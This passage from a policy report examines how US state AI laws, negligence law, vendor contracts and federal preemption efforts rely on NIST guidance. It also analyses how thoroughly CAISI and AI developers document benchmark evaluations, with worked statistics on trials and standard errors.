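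Suppose an employee at the firm with the 75% score secretly configures its chatbot to give worse answers to members of one religion. An internal review discovers this too late to undo the harm, and the attorney general sues. The firm has to show that it substantially complied with the profile. Its evidence about testing could be either the earlier three-line record or the full report that followed NIST AI 800-2.

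| Evidence | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| Three-line record | Fails: nothing on the benchmark's limits, overlap with training data or statistical variance | Could pass if the firm considered the missing actions and had reasons to skip them |
| Full report | Covers overlap and variance, but not the model's training methods, sources of bias in the data or unmeasured risks | Passes easily on testing |

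Only seven of the 212 actions concern the record of a test, so even the full report is a small part of what a strict court would examine. A firm could meet a demanding overall threshold without keeping any record of its tests. If 150 of the actions were relevant to the firm and the court expected it to have taken 90% of them, the firm could skip 15, including all seven on test records.

The firm could also choose a different framework. The AI RMF is nationally recognized, and the three-line record arguably satisfies its Measure 2.1. The full report might earn the firm little extra credit, because NIST AI 800-2 is guidance on benchmarks and probably does not count as a risk management framework.

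A court could avoid these problems by focusing on the actions relevant to the alleged violation and expecting written reasons for any the company skipped. In the religion case, those would mainly be the fairness and bias actions under Measure 2.11. The 75% score would then hardly matter, whichever record the company kept. The useful evidence would be separate results for customers of different religions.

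The Texas defense is also uncertain because it refers to the "most recent version" of the profile. If NIST deleted the actions on bias while removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion, the defense would change without a vote in the Texas Legislature.

### Montana, California and New York

The Montana Legislature's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires a company that lets a critical AI system control critical infrastructure to write a reasonable risk management policy. The policy must consider the latest version of NIST's AI RMF or another recognized framework, such as the international standard printed in the law as "ISO/IEC 4200" (probably a slip for 42001). A plan prepared under federal requirements also satisfies the law.

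The word "considers" makes this a weak requirement, as it did in NIST's outline for a documentation standard. A water company whose AI system runs its pumps could consider Measure 2.1, decide not to use it and still comply with the law, provided its policy is reasonable. It can also write the policy after it starts using the system. The original bill was stricter about how systems operate, though not about records. It would have required the ability to return control to people within a reasonable time, but legislators removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*.

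California's SB 53 is stricter but covers far fewer companies. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices.

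The Office of the Governor of California (2025) summarized this as a duty to describe how the company "has incorporated" those standards. The statute is looser, so a developer could explain that it reviews national standards but has adopted none. It could also argue that the AI RMF is a framework, not a standard, since SB 53 does not define "national standards" or name NIST.

SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own published framework, so a company that promises there to follow NIST's voluntary advice turns that advice into a legal duty. For example, if the framework states that the developer will record the number of trials in every evaluation, as NIST AI 800-2 suggests, failing to do so could cost the developer up to $1 million per violation. This liability may lead cautious lawyers to prefer vague promises.

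When large developers release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A developer could report that a model "did not provide meaningful help" with biological weapons but leave out the prompts and the number of attempts. Developers can also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. They must keep the redacted material for five years, but this requirement may not cover raw test logs because it applies only to what they removed from the published documents.

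Developers also send California summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalties.

New York's RAISE Act is very similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats California's wording on national standards, except that a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A developer that wrote only a single sentence about reviewing national standards would therefore find it harder to defend in New York than in California.

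New York could also become more specific about records, because the act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules. The office could use them to explain what a useful summary of an assessment contains, if it decides that the act allows this. The law firm Davis Polk notes that developers will also have to file disclosures.

### Negligence and reasonable care

NIST's guidance can also matter in a lawsuit under a law that doesn't mention it. In a negligence case, an injured person has to show, among other things, that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. A court can consider published guidance in deciding what reasonable care involved, but whether the company followed voluntary guidance does not automatically determine whether it was negligent.

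Common practice does not settle the question either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm, partly because the tugs lacked working radios, even though the industry had no general custom of carrying them. A developer therefore could not fully defend itself by arguing that its rivals also skipped an inexpensive safety test.

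The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later proposed that skipping a precaution is negligent if its burden (*B*) is less than the probability of the harm (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*). Suppose the developer of a meal-planning chatbot could spend $20,000 a year on tests for dangerous advice about allergies, and the tests would cut the yearly chance of a $500,000 injury from 10% to 2%. The expected saving is 0.08 × $500,000, or $40,000 a year, which is more than the tests cost, so skipping them looks negligent. Courts do not apply the formula mechanically, and real probabilities are rarely so clear.

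The injured customer could cite NIST's guidance to show that the developer should have known about the precaution. The developer could cite it to show that its testing matched expert advice, and that argument would be more persuasive with a detailed record of the testing than with a three-line one.

A poor record rarely injures anyone by itself, so the customer with the allergy would gain little by proving that the developer forgot to write down the number of trials. The customer would need to show that reasonable testing would have revealed the danger, or that the developer found it and did nothing. The record is evidence on both points, and the customer's lawyers can usually demand relevant documents once a lawsuit begins. The AI RMF sets no retention period, but companies generally have to preserve such documents when they expect a lawsuit, which makes deleting a test record much riskier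 at that stage.

ArentFox Schiff notes that Colorado's new law, SB 26-189, drops the 2024 act's duty of care, while Goodwin, in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), expects businesses to use governance frameworks to demonstrate reasonable care. Both can be right because SB 26-189 leaves product liability and discrimination law in place, and complying with the new law is no defense under those laws.

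In discrimination cases, Colorado's new law also divides fault between the developer and the company that used the tool. The lender would probably bear more of the fault if the developer had disclosed the 60% accuracy in one region and the lender ignored it. The developer would bear more if it had hidden the figure, and in either case the test record could be worth a lot of money.

### Test records in private contracts

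A private customer often has no right to see a developer's test records unless a contract provides one. The laws in Texas and Colorado give customers no new right to sue, and California's public summaries cover only catastrophic risks. A bank that wants to know how often its chatbot quotes the wrong fee would therefore rely more on its contract than on any of the five statutes.

The simplest contract clause would be "The vendor shall comply with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework." It has the same weakness as the Texas defense, because the vendor could hand over the three-line record and argue that it had complied with Measure 2.1.

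A better clause names the records themselves. This one is invented:

> For each model version it supplies, the Vendor shall give the Customer a report on every benchmark score it has used to market that version. The report shall state the version, test dates, testers, source of the questions, prompts, tools, sampling settings, number of trials per question, grading method, score, standard error and known overlap with training data. The Vendor shall keep the result for each question for three years and provide it within ten days of a request.

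Under this clause, firm A could not advertise its 75% score without telling the bank about the five attempts per question. If it refused, the bank could sue for breach of contract without waiting for an attorney general to act. The clause does not mention NIST, so a later revision of NIST's guidance would not change what the vendor must disclose. A small customer may lack the bargaining power to get these terms, but it could still ask for the same list before buying.

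If the vendor has good reason to keep its questions or a valuable prompt secret, the contract could let the bank's experts inspect them under a confidentiality agreement.

Companies often agree by contract that one will cover the other's legal costs and damages. Colorado's new law, SB 26-189, voids such a clause where it would protect a developer or user of an automated tool from liability for its own discriminatory conduct. The law makes an exception for developers whose customers use a tool in ways the developer never intended. A lender therefore cannot rely on its supplier to pay for the lender's own discrimination, which gives the lender a stronger reason to test the tool and keep the results.

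### Federal attempts to override state laws

President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order could lead to lawsuits, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress can override, or "preempt", state laws by passing a federal law.

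Two proposals in 2026 would do that. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill on June 4. The bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

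That wording would most clearly affect California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which regulate the companies that train the largest models. Montana's law covers organizations that use AI, so it would probably survive. Texas and Colorado regulate both developers and users, and courts might have to decide which parts of their laws target "development".

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Neither proposal appears to have become law by early December 2026, so companies still have to follow the state laws. California's SB 53 already provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

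A federal law could increase the influence of NIST's guidance even if it removed the state provisions that mention the guidance. If Congress imposed a duty of care without specifying how companies should test their models, courts would need some basis for deciding what careful testing involves, and NIST's publications would be an obvious source. Whether a company kept a three-line record of a test or one detailed enough to reproduce it could then matter in every state.

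## How NIST and developers record evaluations in practice

CAISI wrote NIST's draft benchmark practices and also tests models, so its reports show how much of the advice an experienced evaluator follows. The online journal Just Security counted five CAISI reports since January 2025 on Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

### CAISI's report on GLM-5.2

In July 2026, CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its 21-page report at least partly covers every point on the record checklist.

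| Checklist point | In the GLM-5.2 report | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exact system and version | A compressed copy of GLM-5.2 on CAISI's own servers | Exact versions of the US models |
| Test items and their source | A description of each benchmark; item counts for six of the nine capability benchmarks | The questions in private tests; three item counts |
| Prompts and tools | The mathematics prompt in full; agent software and budgets | Most other prompts |
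| Sampling settings and number of trials | "Developer-recommended settings" | The settings' values; trials per item on capability benchmarks |
| Grading method | The scoring rule for each capability benchmark | Names of the models that graded answers |
| Results with uncertainty | Standard errors | How CAISI calculated them; item-level results |
| Known limits, including overlap with training data | Several, such as possible differences from Z.ai's own service | Overlap for each public benchmark |
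| Who tested and when | CAISI; a report date of July 8 | Test dates |

CAISI doesn't explain these omissions, though it does explain many of its other choices. For example, it used the compressed copy because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users, and it reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check its setup. It also says that it turned off some safeguards on the US models when measuring capabilities, so the public versions might refuse some of the same tasks.

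CAISI disclosed in a note that it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics with a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, and that scores were 5–10% lower without it. That effect is larger than the standard error of any mathematics score in the report. The scores for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro match those CAISI had published in May, before GLM-5.2 came out, so those models probably did not get the same prompt. GLM-5.2 beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by only about two points on two of the three mathematics benchmarks, and a reader who knew only the scores and standard errors would give those leads too much weight.

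The number of trials is missing, but the scores provide some evidence of it. On a benchmark of 30 mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6%. One trial per problem could produce 96.7% or 100%, but nothing in between. The score fits 207 correct answers out of 210, or seven trials per problem. The reported standard error of 0.8 points also fits, since √(0.986 × 0.014 / 210) is about 0.008.

If CAISI did calculate it that way, it made the mistake described earlier of treating repeated answers to the same problem as separate problems. The standard error for accuracy on similar problems depends on which problems the three wrong answers came from, which item-level results would show. It would still be about 0.8 points if they came from three different problems, but about 1.4 if all three came from one.

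Almost all the other mathematics scores fit the same pattern, with four trials per problem on the two larger benchmarks. The exception is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which scored 95.0 ± 3.5 on a benchmark of 58 problems. Those numbers fit 38 correct answers out of 40, which would mean CAISI did not test the model on every problem. The report does not mention a smaller sample.

The report's date is also uncertain. The cover is dated July 8, but the text includes Z.ai's market value on July 17, so CAISI evidently edited the report after the cover date. A change log would show whether CAISI also changed any results.

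### The reports on Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

Two weeks later, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute released a shorter web report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The institutes ran only a few tests, citing the "specifics" of how Moonshot hosted the model.

The Kimi K3 evaluation describes its trials more clearly than the GLM-5.2 report does. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of 10 attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. The 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%, so the test shows that the model can complete the attack but gives little information about how often it would. The evaluation compares Kimi K3 with "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without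 naming them.

The two July reports also give different results for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. The earlier report gives 21.4 ± 0.9 and the later one 24%. If the standard error is right, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But a model scores points for each of 16 milestones per flaw, and a model that gets stuck early misses most of the later ones. If CAISI treated the milestones as independent, the true error is larger than 0.9. CAISI may also have changed the settings or the code. Neither report gives a code version, which NIST's draft benchmark practices recommend recording for situations like this.

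CAISI's May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro records that CAISI committed to a set of benchmarks in advance, a detail that the checklist omits. CAISI therefore could not pick the benchmarks on which the model did badly, which makes the gap between its results and DeepSeek's own much more convincing. However, the table of benchmark scores has no margins of error, and one score for DeepSeek V4 Pro is an estimate from an unspecified subset of the tasks. CAISI also promised fuller descriptions of its scoring method and of PortBench, its private software test. The GLM-5.2 report has a page on the scoring method and a paragraph on PortBench, but neither full description appears to have come out by early December.

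Another CAISI report documents a change to a test well. Between testing DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, CAISI added questions to its test of how often models repeat Chinese Communist Party talking points. NIST warns directly under the chart that the two sets of scores are not comparable.

### The dispute over publishing results

Outsiders can check only the reports that CAISI publishes. In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the executive order on frontier models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Budd asked the White House in a letter to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", because open findings help other researchers (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

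CAISI then published both July reports, so the pause was either short or incomplete. But in November, the Associated Press reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). NIST still released its draft on uplift studies later that month, but that draft is a guideline and contains no results for a named model.

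According to PBS News, the same investigation found that officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. This affects the last checklist point, because readers can infer less about the tester's independence from the name "CAISI" if another office has a say in the work.

### The AI Technology Evaluation program

NIST runs a separate program, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), and promises to make the results public. It announced the program on July 27, 2026, with testing scheduled to begin in August, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. Companies and researchers submit models, and NIST tests them on data the developers have never seen. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three initial tests, all of which combine images with text.

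| Subject | What the test is for | Trials | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Controlling tiny semiconductor devices that hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Human genome | Checking differences between a person's DNA and a reference genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Public safety | Recognizing emergencies in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

"Trials" here probably means items, but the page does not define the word, so 3,000 trials could also be 600 images with five attempts each.

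A detection cost function gives separate weights to missed events and false alarms. Suppose one model misses 10 emergencies and raises 50 false alarms, while another misses 4 and raises 120. If a miss counts as much as 10 false alarms, the first model has the lower cost, 150 against 160. If a miss counts as much as 20, the second model has the lower cost, 200 against 250. A published score is therefore hard to interpret without the weights. NIST links a plan for each test, and that plan is the natural place to state them.

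Anyone who accepts the program's agreement and rules can take part by submitting a model or by providing a dataset and a task. In return, data providers learn how leading models perform on their own problem. NIST (2026) plans to accept only a "very limited number" of extra tests and models in the first of four phases, but hopes eventually to have hundreds of tasks, datasets and domains.

NIST will publish a leaderboard with the dataset, task, model name, metric, score and uncertainty for each eligible model. It will also identify the organization that submitted each model, and it plans to publish summary reports at least once a year. These records would be better than many that NIST's voluntary guidance would accept, but the planned fields do not include the model's version, the prompt, the sampling settings or the test date. In July, the overview's list of models contained only a placeholder,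 "Example Model 1".

NIST's *FAQs* also caution against expecting a model to perform as well on new data and tasks. A model that reads quantum-dot images well may read X-rays poorly.

### Secret questions and repeatable tests

AITE's secrecy keeps developers from training on the test items, but it also keeps other laboratories from repeating the test or checking NIST's answer key.

CAISI's results suggest why keeping test questions private can be worth the drawbacks. GLM-5.2 scored about 4 points below Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software benchmark, but about 18 points below it on the private PortBench. A buyer who saw only the public scores would have thought the two models nearly equal. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of two newer versions of Opus. Leaked questions may not explain the whole difference between the benchmarks, because PortBench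 tests a different skill (rewriting a program in another programming language).

Keeping an answer key secret makes its mistakes hard to find. If 5% of the answers are wrong, a perfect model will score about 95%, and outsiders won't be able to see why. The Princeton researchers found grading errors in a customer-service benchmark because they could read its tasks.

Keeping test questions secret also protects a test less as it is reused. A developer can submit 20 versions of a model and advertise the best score without ever seeing a question. Testing a model through its developer's service sends the questions to that developer. CAISI avoided this with the Chinese models by running them on its own servers, but it tested the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services.

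The compromise suggested earlier for transcripts, publishing a few examples and letting outsiders inspect the rest, would help here too. An evaluator could also publish old questions once it has replaced them, or number each secret question and publish every model's result on it. Readers could then calculate a proper standard error or spot a question that every strong model gets "wrong". Some outside inspection would be worthwhile even though NIST describes AITE as a neutral third party, because a neutral evaluator can still have a faulty answer key.

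### What developers leave out

In the largest study of reporting, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, interviewed people who run or use evaluations, and listed what a report should contain. Their software then collected published results from leaderboards, testing tools and community contributions, matched different names for the same model, and checked which fields had been filled in. The collection covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results.

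To pass the reproducibility check, a record of an ordinary benchmark needed only the temperature (the setting for randomness) and the maximum length of an answer. Records of agent tests also needed details such as the evaluation plan and limits.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Combinations of model, benchmark and metric that lack at least one required field | 96.5% |
| Combinations with no temperature | 93.9% |
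| Combinations with no maximum answer length | 95.6% |
| Agent tests with no plan or limits | 100% |
| Required fields filled in by developers, where an outside evaluator also reported | 0.0% |
| Required fields filled in by those outside evaluators | 16.6% |
| Pairs of model and benchmark with results from only one party | 98.2% |

The most striking comparison, between developers and outsiders, rests on only 180 model-benchmark pairs. Documentation of the benchmarks themselves was also thin. The median benchmark had information for about three of the 28 desired fields (10.7%).

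When several organizations reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences could be due to chance, because the threshold is not adjusted for sample size. On a 100-question test, two laboratories' scores could easily differ by five points even if both reported their results honestly.

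"Missing" in this study means that the field was empty in the collected record. A developer might have put the temperature in a footnote that the software did not collect. CAISI's phrase "developer-recommended settings" might also count as missing, although a reader could look the settings up. The 100% figure for agent tests should be read with particular caution because CAISI's reports do publish budgets for agents. Reuel and colleagues argue that the gaps are in the public record and would persist on any platform using the same sources. That is probably true of the general pattern, but the exact percentages depend on how well those sources copied the original reports.

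In a smaller study, *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) tried to summarize the published evaluations of three popular models on short standard forms. They often found missing or inconsistent information about what a benchmark was meant to measure, which metric the developer had used, and how the developer had prompted the model. Three models are too few to show how common these problems are.

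Dhar and colleagues' sample card for OLMo 2, an open model, gives the exact model name and a metric for each of nine capability benchmarks. Three benchmarks have a score without worked examples in the prompt. The other six have only scores with 3 to 15 examples, so a rival tested without examples would be hard to compare on those six. The card also lacks some items on the record checklist, namely the number of trials, the sampling settings, any margin of error, overlap with training data, the tester and the date. Some of these gaps come from the form, which Dhar and colleagues kept short so that developers would use it. Adding the number of trials and a standard error would take two more columns.

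Some developers publish no safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only 31 had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to a specific model, and nine had one by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813, though the companies may have tested those models privately. It counted only whether a result existed, so a one-line score and a 50-page report would count equally.

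### Whether NIST's guidance made a difference

None of these studies can show whether developers follow NIST's guidance internally. A firm could keep every prompt and transcript on its own servers and publish only a score, such as 75%. Measure 2.1 of the AI RMF calls for documentation, not publication, so an empty field on a public leaderboard does not prove that a firm ignored it.

Good records are equally weak evidence that the guidance worked. CAISI's May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro defines its token budgets by reference to CAISI's September 2025 DeepSeek evaluation, which NIST announced in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI was already documenting this setting four months before it released the draft that recommends doing so. The draft may reflect existing habits as much as it created new ones. Other developers may keep good records because customers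 ask for them, or because their testing software saves the settings.

Researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing the same developers' reports before and after January 2026, when CAISI released the draft. The Evaluation Cards software could help because it can repeat the same check as new results arrive. But California's SB 53 took effect the same month, so any improvement in the largest developers' reports could be due to the law.

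Surveys of how many organizations "use the AI RMF" have a different weakness, which is that the firm with the three-line test record could truthfully answer yes. The firms that reply may also be unrepresentative, like the customers who answered the bank's survey. A better survey would choose firms at random, ask each for the record of its latest test, and count how many of the eight checklist points each record contains.
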